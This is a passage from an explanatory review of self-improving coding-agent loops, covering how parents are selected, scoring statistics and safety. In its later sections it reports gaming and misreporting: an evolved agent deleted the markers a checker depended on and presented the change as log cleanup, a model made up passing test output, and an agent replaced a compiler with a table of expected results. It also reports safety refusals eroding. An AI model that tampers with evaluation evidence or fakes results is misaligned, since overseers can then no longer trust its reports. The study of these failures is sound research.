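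The formula has a flaw. Only working children count, so a parent whose children are all broken keeps its full weight, and the loop can go on wasting iterations on it. The agents can't fix this themselves, because the formula is outside the code that they may edit. (Hyperagents, a successor from 2026, opens more of the improvement process to editing.)

### What the runs found

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, which contains real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, and Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages. The best evolved agent raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0% and the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

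These scores are now out of date. A later experiment, in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), began with an agent that used an open model with 35 billion weights and solved 68.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench sample before any evolution. The comparisons between versions of the loop are still useful, because those versions all ran on the same models.

The Polyglot score also depends on which tasks are counted. It rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that the search favoured agents that happened to suit its 50 tasks.

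Most of the successful edits were ordinary software improvements. The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the starting agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

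Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system to find out which parts matter.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edit the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row is a poor test of whether to keep weak candidates, even though it makes the archive look essential. That version replaces its agent with every working child, even a worse one, so its performance can decline over time. A fairer comparison is with always editing the best agent, which is SICA's rule. The archive's advantage over that rule is about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, and the Polyglot gap amounts to four tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points,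 so the gap is probably real, but the paper reports no repeated runs of the reduced versions.

The archive's advantage may come not only from stepping stones but also from spreading modifications across several agents, which makes the loop less exposed to lucky scores. An agent's score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so the top score in the archive is often partly due to luck. A loop that always modifies the top agent can spend many iterations on an agent whose score was inflated this way.

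The version in which the starting agent makes every edit keeps the archive, but the evolved agents no longer modify themselves. The full system scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench, and 51.3% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in this version. This is evidence that the evolved agents were also better at making edits, although the comparison may again be based on a single run of each version.

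A SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions it was compared with, one with a fixed editor and one with only the latest agent, cost about $10,000 each. The full system probably cost more because more of its agents passed the first 10 tasks and went on to the expensive ones. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. For the same money, a developer could have run either cheaper version twice and kept the better result.

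The improvements carried over to other models in some cases. On SWE-bench, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5% when both were switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini to run the tests, the evolved agent's advantage shrank to about three tasks out of 225 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The evolved harness seems to have fixed problems specific to o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues also count this result as evidence of generality.

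### Judging a parent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula assumes that a high-scoring agent is also a good starting point for further improvement. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the rating each method gave an agent with the best score its descendants later reached. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. An agent may score well by luck, or because of changes that make its code harder to improve further. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for self-improvement claims, uses the same mismatch to illustrate that solving tasks and producing better agents are different abilities.

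The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. (Julian Huxley was a biologist who used the term for a common ancestor's complete family.) If the members of agent *a*'s clade have together solved *S* tasks and failed *F*, its estimated "clade metaproductivity" is

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{S}{S + F}$$

Suppose agent X solved 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solved 8 and 7 of 20. Agent Y solved only 9 of 20, but its two children solved 12 and 13. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually modify Y next, even though X's own score is higher (60% against 45%), because Y's clade (Y and its children) solved 34 of 60 tasks and X's clade solved 27.

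It chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing promising options against little-tested ones. For each agent, the system draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\tau(1 + S),\ \tau(1 + F)\big)$$

and it modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution covers the success rates that are plausible given the clade's record. It is wide when there are few results, so a little-tested agent sometimes wins. The factor τ is 1 at the start and grows as the budget runs out, which makes the choice less random. In a contest between X and Y alone, Y would win about 90% of the time with τ = 1 and about 96% with τ = 2, its value halfway through the budget.

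The system also tests agents one task at a time, while the Darwin Gödel Machine tests them on whole batches. It creates a new agent only when the number of agents is no larger than *N*^0.6, where *N* is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, or 15 tests for each. That is far too few to judge an agent by its own results, but results from the whole clade provide more evidence. A new agent has no descendants, so its rating is only its own score. The method becomes more informative as the tree grows.

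The clade rating predicted descendants better, with correlations of 0.78 on the SWE-bench sample and 0.63 on Polyglot. These correlations are weighted toward predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. Wang and colleagues then gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same models and up to 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot sample | CPU-hours |
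|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored highest on both benchmarks, but it beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only about two tasks on each. Its saving in CPU-hours is much larger, at least partly because of better engineering, since it starts another step on each processor as soon as the last one ends. The final scores therefore add little support for the clade idea beyond what the correlations provide.

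In a longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. SWE-agent, a leading human-written harness, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same model, GPT-5-mini, so the evolved agent roughly matched it.

### Giving each edit more evidence

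The Darwin and Huxley machines base each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, keeps the Huxley machine's method of choosing parents and changes what the parent sees when it edits its code. There are three kinds of edit:

- **Clonal mutation** uses one failed attempt, as before.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** uses the same agent's attempts at two different tasks. If both went wrong in a similar way, the fault is more likely to be in the agent than in some peculiarity of one task.
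- **Cross-lineage hybridization** uses attempts at the same task by two agents from different lineages. If one of them succeeded, the other can look for what it did differently and adapt that to its own code.

In hybridization, the failing agent reads about the other agent's behaviour and writes its own version, rather than swapping pieces of code as in genetic programming. The new kinds of edit need no extra tests, because the archive already holds the logs. When assigning tasks, the system favours those that an earlier agent failed, so that more agents attempt the same difficult tasks, giving it more attempts to compare.

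Liu and colleagues compared the system with the Huxley machine, allowing each to run 200 tests and create 24 new agents. They then tested the agents evolved on Polyglot, without further changes, on two other benchmarks.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (not used in the search) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
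| SWE-bench Multilingual (not used in the search) | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The first row is weak evidence because the five-point lead amounts to only three tasks. The Polyglot lead is much larger, and the last two rows matter most because they are held-out scores. The Mendel agent also scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, so its improvement was not limited to the 60 tasks used in the search. Gains this large from changing only the harness suggest that the starting agent used its model poorly on these exercises.

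Removing either new kind of edit lowered the Polyglot score, to 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. But the version without hybridization still has reaction-norm mutation, and it scored below the Huxley machine (77.9%), which has neither edit. Either reaction-norm mutation doesn't help by itself, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to few seeds.

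The original Darwin machine was not run on these benchmarks, and the Mendel machine was compared with it only in a simulation. The simulation represents an agent as a string of correct and incorrect features, and each edit tries to repair one. When the Mendel machine's edits were more likely to pick an incorrect feature, it improved fastest. Without this advantage, it did about as well as the Huxley machine. The advantage is built into the simulation, so the results show how quickly better edits would add up but not whether real edits are better.

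### When every candidate uses the same idea

An archive is less useful if all its candidates are versions of one idea. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that long runs often narrow to one idea. They gave one agent the same programming-contest problem eight times. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the weaker runs did not catch up even with much more computing time.

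To see what the runs were trying, the researchers had a language model compare programs in threes and judge which of two was more similar in approach to the third. They used some of these judgments to draw a map that placed similar programs close together. The map agreed with 85% of the judgments held back to check it, where guessing would give 50%. Most runs stayed in one small region of the map, which the paper calls an "idea basin". *PACEvolve* (2026) describes the same tendency in evolutionary agents, whose new ideas often resemble those already in their prompts. The researcher agents in Athanor also settled early on similar approaches.

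As a remedy, Cai and colleagues keep the agent's files but delete its conversation. In their standard schedule, four agents start from nothing, and the one with the best score continues alone. After a third of the budget, and again after two-thirds, the harness makes four copies of the current agent's files and starts an agent on each with an empty conversation. Each of the four gets about 6% of the budget, and the best one continues. The method resembles population-based training, except that it copies files instead of a network's weights and deletes the conversation instead of randomly changing the training settings.

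They tested it on 13 tasks, such as packing shapes, scheduling jobs and shrinking an image classifier. A run cost between about $60 and $1,000 and lasted up to 107 hours. Every method had the same budget. The scores below are rescaled so that the lowest result on each task is 0 and the highest is 1.

| Method | Average over 13 tasks |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 |
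| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 |

The method had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks, even though it discards nine of its twelve branches, which together use about 54% of the budget. The winning lineage usually outperforms a single long run with less than half the computing time.

The rescaling exaggerates some differences. On one task the averages ranged only from 72.59 to 72.81, yet that task counts as much as any other. But on two tasks, the average was roughly twice that of either alternative.

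Deleting the conversation and branching both help. On 11 of the tasks, a single run averaged 0.45. Deleting the conversation alone raised the average to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and the two together raised it to 0.71. In a run on the shape-packing task, three of the four restarted agents kept refining the old approach. The fourth moved to a different region of the map, about ten times as far as any single run moved in one step after its early stage. The run with the restarted agents finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

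These results also help explain how the Darwin Gödel Machine avoids getting stuck. Each edit starts from an archived parent's code and a new diagnosis, without the conversation that produced the parent. Fork-and-flush similarly keeps finished work and discards the reasoning behind it.

### Does the choice of parent matter?

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) argue that much of this machinery is unnecessary. They compared two simple methods with specialised systems. Plain sampling asks a language model for many complete programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates programs in batches. After the first batch, the prompt for each new program includes three programs chosen at random, regardless of score, from those in the previous batch that ran without errors.

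The simple methods were compared mainly with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI that resembles AlphaEvolve, and also with AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions.

| Tasks | Limit for each task | Opponent | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | matched or beat it on 4 | matched or beat it on 6 |
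| 10 difficult optimization problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | beat it on 8 | beat it on 8 |
| 10 machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | beat it on 2 | beat it on 6 |

Plain sampling and sequential sampling both tied with ShinkaEvolve on the same two mathematical problems. On the rest, plain sampling won two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. Sequential sampling therefore roughly matched a far more complex system. Each ShinkaEvolve result in this row comes from a single run.

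The formulation of a problem mattered more than the search method. One of the nine problems is to lower an upper bound on a constant that describes functions and their Fourier transforms. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods reached the same value. The search builds its function by adding up a fixed list of polynomials. Gideoni and colleagues rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight instead of four. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. A loop normally can't make this kind of change because the formulation is part of the evaluator, which the loop is not allowed to edit.

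Giving expert hints to only one system in a comparison can also make that system look better than its rival. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for a circle-packing problem includes such hints, and with it the system found the best known packing in all three runs. With a prompt that only described the task, it found it in one run out of three.

Gideoni and colleagues' experiment on harnesses is the most relevant to evolving agents. ShinkaEvolve, plain sampling and the earlier system ADAS each searched for a harness that would help a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answer questions from the AIME mathematics competition. The search used the 30 questions from 2024, each asked three times, and the final test used the 2025 questions. For comparison, the researchers hand-coded a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

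Every harness the searches found did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 questions. The harnesses' accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two years, while the majority vote's fell by about 5, so harder questions explain only part of the drop. Most of the rest is probably because the searches selected harnesses that had scored well by luck. At around 50% accuracy, a score from 90 answers has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the best of 50 equally good harnesses would appear up to 12 points better than it is. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen harnesses more thoroughly, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from plain sampling.

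More careful testing helped, although a more complex search had not. When the most promising harnesses from plain sampling were retested on more answers before one was chosen, the winner did about as well as the ten-answer majority vote. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) also found that simple human designs were hard to beat. In its reasoning tests, only 5 of the 39 combinations of agent and task produced a harness that scored above the human-built baseline's average.

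This is good evidence against expensive search on small problems, but weaker evidence about loops like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Plain sampling works well when testing a program costs almost nothing, but at $350 per agent, the whole $22,000 budget would pay for testing about 60. Coding harnesses also have more room for improvement than harnesses for short mathematics questions, because a coding agent has to find files, edit them and run tests, and can fail at any of these steps. The Mendel machine's held-out gains of 10 and 13 points would be hard to explain as lucky selection.

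Sequential sampling is also only a partial counterexample, because it shows the model earlier programs that later candidates can inherit from. Gideoni and colleagues describe both baselines as simple forms of code evolution. The success of sequential sampling suggests that careful selection of parents adds little on these problems, but not that inheritance is useless. AlphaEvolve did worse when it could not build on its earlier programs. Some problems may also need a much longer search. On the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while with a $20 budget the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402.

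Gideoni and colleagues reply that their results probably hold at much larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open mathematical statements, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. The evidence from fork-and-flush, at similar prices, is more mixed. It clearly beat the best of four independent runs, so building on shared progress worked better than starting again. But it uses about the simplest possible selection rule, taking the highest of four scores.

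None of the three Gödel machine papers shows whether a loop that costs thousands of dollars does better than a simple method with the same budget. Even the reduced versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine all build on earlier agents. A fair test would spend $22,000 on a loop that picks parents at random from the working agents, then compare the best agent from each search on tasks that neither search had used.

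## How candidates are scored, and what the scores miss

Every way of choosing parents depends on scores, and a loop that tries many candidates will find some whose scores are too high. The cause may be luck, a test that measures something other than the developer's goal, or a candidate that has interfered with the test. The selected agents may also have lost something no test measured, such as a model's refusal to help with harmful requests.

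### Luck

Suppose a loop tests 20 candidates that are all equally good, and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, about what a test of 1,000 questions gives. The scores differ only by chance, and the loop keeps the highest. If the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high by an average of

$$c_n \, \sigma$$

where σ is the standard error and *cₙ* is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 candidates *cₙ* is 1.87, so the winner appears 2.8 points better than it is.

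| Equally good candidates | Winner's excess, one run each | Winner's excess, four runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |

In practice, candidates differ in true quality. If that quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-scoring of 20 candidates will lead the average by about 3.4 points, but only 1 point of that lead is a real difference in quality. Selection still works, but true quality improves much more slowly than the scores do.

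A strict loop can also lose real improvements this way. Once a candidate becomes the current best through a lucky score, a better challenger may fail to match that score. Retesting the current best candidate alongside each challenger avoids this.

The last column of the table shows the benefit of repeated seeds. Four runs of each candidate halve the error, at four times the cost. But repeats only average out whatever changes between them. If every repeat uses the same 1,000 questions, the loop will still favour candidates that happen to suit those questions. A test of the winner on new questions costs far less than retesting everything, and it gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's true score. (Athanor's researcher agents also relied on repeated evaluations.)

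Staged testing uses most of the testing budget on the candidates that might win. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested agents in stages of 10, 60 and 200 tasks. For an agent that solves half its tasks, the standard errors at these stages are about 16, 6 and 4 percentage points. An agent reached the last stage only if it solved more than 40% of the first 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two. Those 60 tasks also counted towards its score on all 200, so a score 5 points too high by luck on the 60 would add 1.5 points to the final score. Scoring finalists only on the 140 new tasks would remove this bias.

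### Statistical tests for accepting a change

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The loop can use any development scores to pick a candidate. It then freezes that candidate, compares it with the current version on freshly drawn test cases, and adopts it only if the evidence is strong enough.

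The usual 5% error limit is too loose for a long run. If a loop tests 40 useless changes, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. The method therefore divides one error budget, δ, among all the tests in the run. The *k*th test gets the limit

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With a budget of 5%, the limit is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These limits never add up to more than 5%, so the chance that the loop ever adopts a change that doesn't help is at most 5%.

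One version of the test works like a series of bets that the candidate is better, starting with a stake of 1. The stake grows by a fixed fraction whenever only the candidate solves a test case, and shrinks by the same fraction whenever only the current version does. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the loop can check the stake at any time and stop early. If each bet is a quarter of the stake, reaching the 40 required in the first test takes 17 wins in a row, and reaching the 2,200 required in the tenth takes 35.

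Wu and colleagues tried this on a small problem where they knew every candidate's true quality. Each loop adjusted one setting of a numerical integration program over 40 rounds, and the researchers ran each policy 2,000 times.

| Policy | Runs that ever accepted a useless or harmful change | Final tasks solved | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a short screening test | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
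| Also require a test with a 5% limit | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also require a test with a shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The tests prevented every bad change in this setting, but they needed eight to nine times as many comparisons and improved the final result by less than two points. The shared budget gave no benefit over the simpler 5% limit. When the researchers made the integration tasks stricter, even the short screening test made no mistakes, so the extra comparisons were unnecessary.

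Strict tests also reject real improvements. Wu and colleagues considered a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons allowed. They calculated a 29% chance of accepting it with a 5% limit, but a chance of under 5% at the tenth test of a shared budget. In their simulations, the shared budget mostly blocked changes that had no effect, and the loops that used it ended up with worse results than those with the simpler limit. A useless change does little direct damage, so a developer who mainly wants progress may be better off accepting a few. The shared budget makes more sense when a developer wants to report that every accepted change was a real improvement.

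A short trial also applied the method to actual training. After an image classifier had trained for 90 epochs, the loop tried lower learning rates. The first change raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the development images and by 11.9 in the confirmation test, so the loop adopted it. The second appeared to add 0.43 points in development, and a loop that relied on that score would have kept it. But in 25,000 confirmation draws it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the loop rejected it.

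Each confirmation took about half a minute, while training each round's three candidates took 70 minutes. Confirmation was fast because it certified one trained checkpoint, which only had to classify more images. To certify a recipe, the loop would have to train several new models with it, which takes more compute than large post-training loops can spare.

### When the score stops tracking the goal

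More testing doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens to coding agents, using 30 tasks that range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. The gap between the two pass rates shows how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

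Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so it doesn't reliably predict the gap on any single task.

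In the most extreme case, a run first produced a real C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For a later candidate, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table instead of writing a compiler. This candidate passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because its visible score was higher.

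Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits like this one were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not use columns that its joining code had produced. Some of the gap is probably due to difficulty rather than hacking, since combining features is harder than building them. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if difficulty were part of the cause.

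Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the C compiler's by 25 points. There was a similar gap in a separate project, where Claude wrote a C compiler under continuous human guidance, using a standard suite of over 900 programs as its target. That compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the standard suite doesn't test for.

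An earlier study by the same group looked at longer searches instead of larger programs. Agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, which the researchers then tested in full training runs. In 74% of cases, the kernel was faster in isolation but training was no faster, or the kernel failed. The gap between the share of tasks with a faster kernel and the share with faster training grew from 26 percentage points after 10 optimization steps to 58 after 100. Some kernels used shortcuts that work only in isolation, such as handling a narrow set of matrix shapes. The method may overstate the problem because even a much faster kernel may save too little total training time to detect above measurement noise.

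The researchers also asked the agents to look for signs of hacking in their own search. On kernels, the hacking rate fell from 79% to 62% when each step had a 15% chance of triggering a review, but it did not fall when the chance was 10% or 20%. A real effect would be unlikely to appear only at 15%. On a second benchmark, reviewing every improvement raised the hacking rate from 44% to 65%. Self-review therefore looks like a poor substitute for a better test.

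### Hidden selection scores

A loop can also select on scores that the agents don't see. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AIDE². Its research agents see a public score while they work on a task, but an outer loop decides which agents to keep by their scores on private data. Tailoring a solution to the public tests doesn't help an agent get kept unless the solution also works on the private ones.

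The private score is held out from the agents, but the outer loop uses it as a development score. After the loop compares 100 agents this way, the winner's score includes some luck, and the surviving agents may be suited to those tasks in particular. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agents on four other benchmarks. A-Evolve-Training also had a misleading development score, and Gideoni and colleagues found that harness searches have picked winners that did worse on new questions.

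The candidates' code must also not be able to access the hidden tests. In AIDE², a private scoring script gave no score if a single test case failed, and one evolved agent included a patch for it. The patch fixed a real flaw, but the same access could presumably have let an agent inflate its own score.

### Evaluators that evolve with the candidates

A program can check whether code runs, but there is no automatic test for whether a research paper is good. A language model can act as the judge, but if the judge never changes, a long search will eventually find its weaknesses. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges evolve too. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

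A judge that changed all the time would make scores from different weeks impossible to compare. The system avoids this by dividing the search into periods:

1. One judge stays fixed for the whole period and grades every candidate.
2. Meanwhile, the loop evolves rival judges and tests them against answers from outside the loop, such as real decisions to accept or reject papers.
3. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it does better on those outside answers. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, so a rival with 80 correct out of 100 beats one with 9 out of 10.
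4. The loop deletes all scores that depended on the old judge and regrades old candidates when it needs them.

On the DeepSWE coding benchmark, the best agent from this system solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, against 75.0% with a fixed evaluator. Both systems also used ordinary tests, and the evolving judge added code reviews. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of only 28 tasks, in which case the lead would be two tasks.

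The evidence from areas without automatic tests is weaker because AI judges also did the final grading. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% from the writer evolved under a fixed judge. No human reviewed the papers. In proof writing, the evolved agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, and a human-designed system averaged 4.07. But one of the three graders came from the same evolutionary run as the agent. Without that grader, the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

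A judge can also be too lenient. The fixed reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but its agreement with the real decisions was 80%, lower than the lenient reviewer's. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the AI papers were any good, so a reviewer could earn it by recognising AI writing instead of bad research. Checking a judge against the outside answers offers limited protection against this, because those answers cover existing papers and not what the evolving writers produce next.

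Evolving the tests is safer where there is a reliable source of correct answers. *Generative Adversarial Loops* (Oj, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to improve shortcuts that reduce the computing resources language models need. One agent invents tests that the current shortcut fails, and another improves the shortcut. The loop keeps a new test only if the full model can pass it without the shortcut, which rules out impossible tests. For one method of compressing a model's working memory, the score on the invented tests rose from 0.35 to 0.97, but the score on an established benchmark rose by only 0.77 points. The weaknesses that the loop found and fixed had little effect on that benchmark.

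*Janus* (2026) evolves evaluators for another reason: to save money when each real test is expensive. A language model writes small programs that predict which candidates will do well. Real test results set the programs' parameters and determine which programs survive. The programs are used only to choose what to test next, so a bad one wastes tests but can't by itself certify a bad candidate.

### The agent that removed the markers

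Reward hacking is harder to detect when a candidate can change the evidence that its evaluator reads. A well-documented case in the Darwin Gödel Machine began with a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside its agents. When the prompt became very long, the model sometimes wrote an imitation of a tool call instead of making one. In one log, it imitated a command to run a project's tests and made up output showing that all six had passed, although no command had been run.

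The hacking appeared in a separate run of 150 iterations, when Zhang and colleagues used the loop to fix this fault, which selection had not caused. They had the harness add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A checker then searched the model's own text for those markers, because their presence there meant the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, half for avoiding imitations and half for using real tools throughout.

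Agent 96 scored 1.67 by improving the records of tool use and removing invented calls from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had stopped logging the markers that the checker looked for, despite instructions not to change them. The checker could no longer detect invented results, and the original problem remained.

Agent 114's score made it look like the best in the run, but the hack is visible in the archive, which stores each agent's ancestry and exact code changes. The edit that produced agent 114 deletes the lines that write the markers and replaces them with a new log format. A code comment describes this as a switch to a structured format, so a hurried reviewer could have mistaken it for routine cleanup.

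The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they found that hacking was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough here because the checker relied on a log that the agent's own code wrote. A record made outside the agent, for example by the sandbox that runs its commands, would have been much harder to defeat. Wu and colleagues also require this separation for their guarantee, since no statistical test is valid if a candidate can rewrite the test or its data. Agents have also cheated on PostTrainBench, a benchmark for autonomous post-training.

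### Properties that nobody scores

A loop that scores only coding ability gives no credit for refusing to write malware. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to such behaviour when agents improve themselves. One agent, which used the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds collecting useful strategies from ordinary programming tasks, with no change to its weights. With these strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded.

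Training had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had invented their own coding problems and learned from solving them, and every model had become less safe. When they repeated the training on two models and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) later also found a decline in three models from different families over 500 steps of self-training with two methods. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to around 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

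*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such losses to selection. It argues that safety reduces performance, so a loop that rewards only performance will gradually remove safety. A loss of 1% per generation would be hard to notice but would compound to about 40% over 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). This assumes a constant rate of loss, but the measured refusal rates fell quickly and then levelled off.

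The experiments don't clearly show an effect of selection. They used self-training and accumulated notes, not an archive of competing candidates. Ordinary programming tasks also contain few requests that a model should refuse, so refusing harmful requests would rarely have lowered an agent's score. A simpler explanation is that each change disturbs earlier safety training and nothing in the loop repairs it. Selection could make this worse if cautious agents scored lower, but these studies did not test that.

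Unscored properties can also improve. In AIDE², reward hacking became less common during the run, even though the loop never measured it. Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful behaviour in their evolved agents, but warned that a loop whose tests leave out safety could amplify faults over generations.

The obvious remedy is to test refusals in every round and reject candidates that do worse. Candidates should be compared with the starting model, not with their parents. On a test of 500 harmful requests, a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 98% is within the range of chance, so a loop that compares each candidate with its parent could accept one small loss after another. Statisticians who study medical software call this problem bio-creep: a regulator that approves each version because it is only slightly worse than the last can end up approving a much worse product. The test also needs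 to include harmless requests, because otherwise a candidate could pass by refusing everything.

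## When the system that makes the changes is itself changed

Development scores and safety tests measure what a candidate does, but recursive self-improvement depends on how good it is at producing better candidates, which they don't measure. So it matters which program writes the changes and whether that program ever changes itself.

| What writes the changes | What improves | Example |
|---|---|---|
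| A fixed optimizer | A product | AlphaEvolve speeding up a kernel |
| A fixed optimizer | An agent | The main run of AIDE² |
| The latest version of the agent | The agent, including its ability to write changes | The Darwin Gödel Machine |

A loop can produce something useful to AI developers without being recursive. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, but its own search procedure stayed fixed, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out.

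A loop is recursive only if it replaces its optimizer with one that is better at making improvements. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, check this with a strict test from earlier work on robots. The old and new optimizers start from the same system and experience, with the same budget. The new optimizer passes only if it produces a better system than the old one does and the gain holds across tasks.

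### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out how a Gödel machine would find the proof it needs before each rewrite. The program has two parts at the start. One solves problems in an ordinary way, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works through pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a proof about it, until it proves that

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current code})$$

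Here *u* is the reward that the machine can expect from the present time *t* until the end of its life at time *T*:

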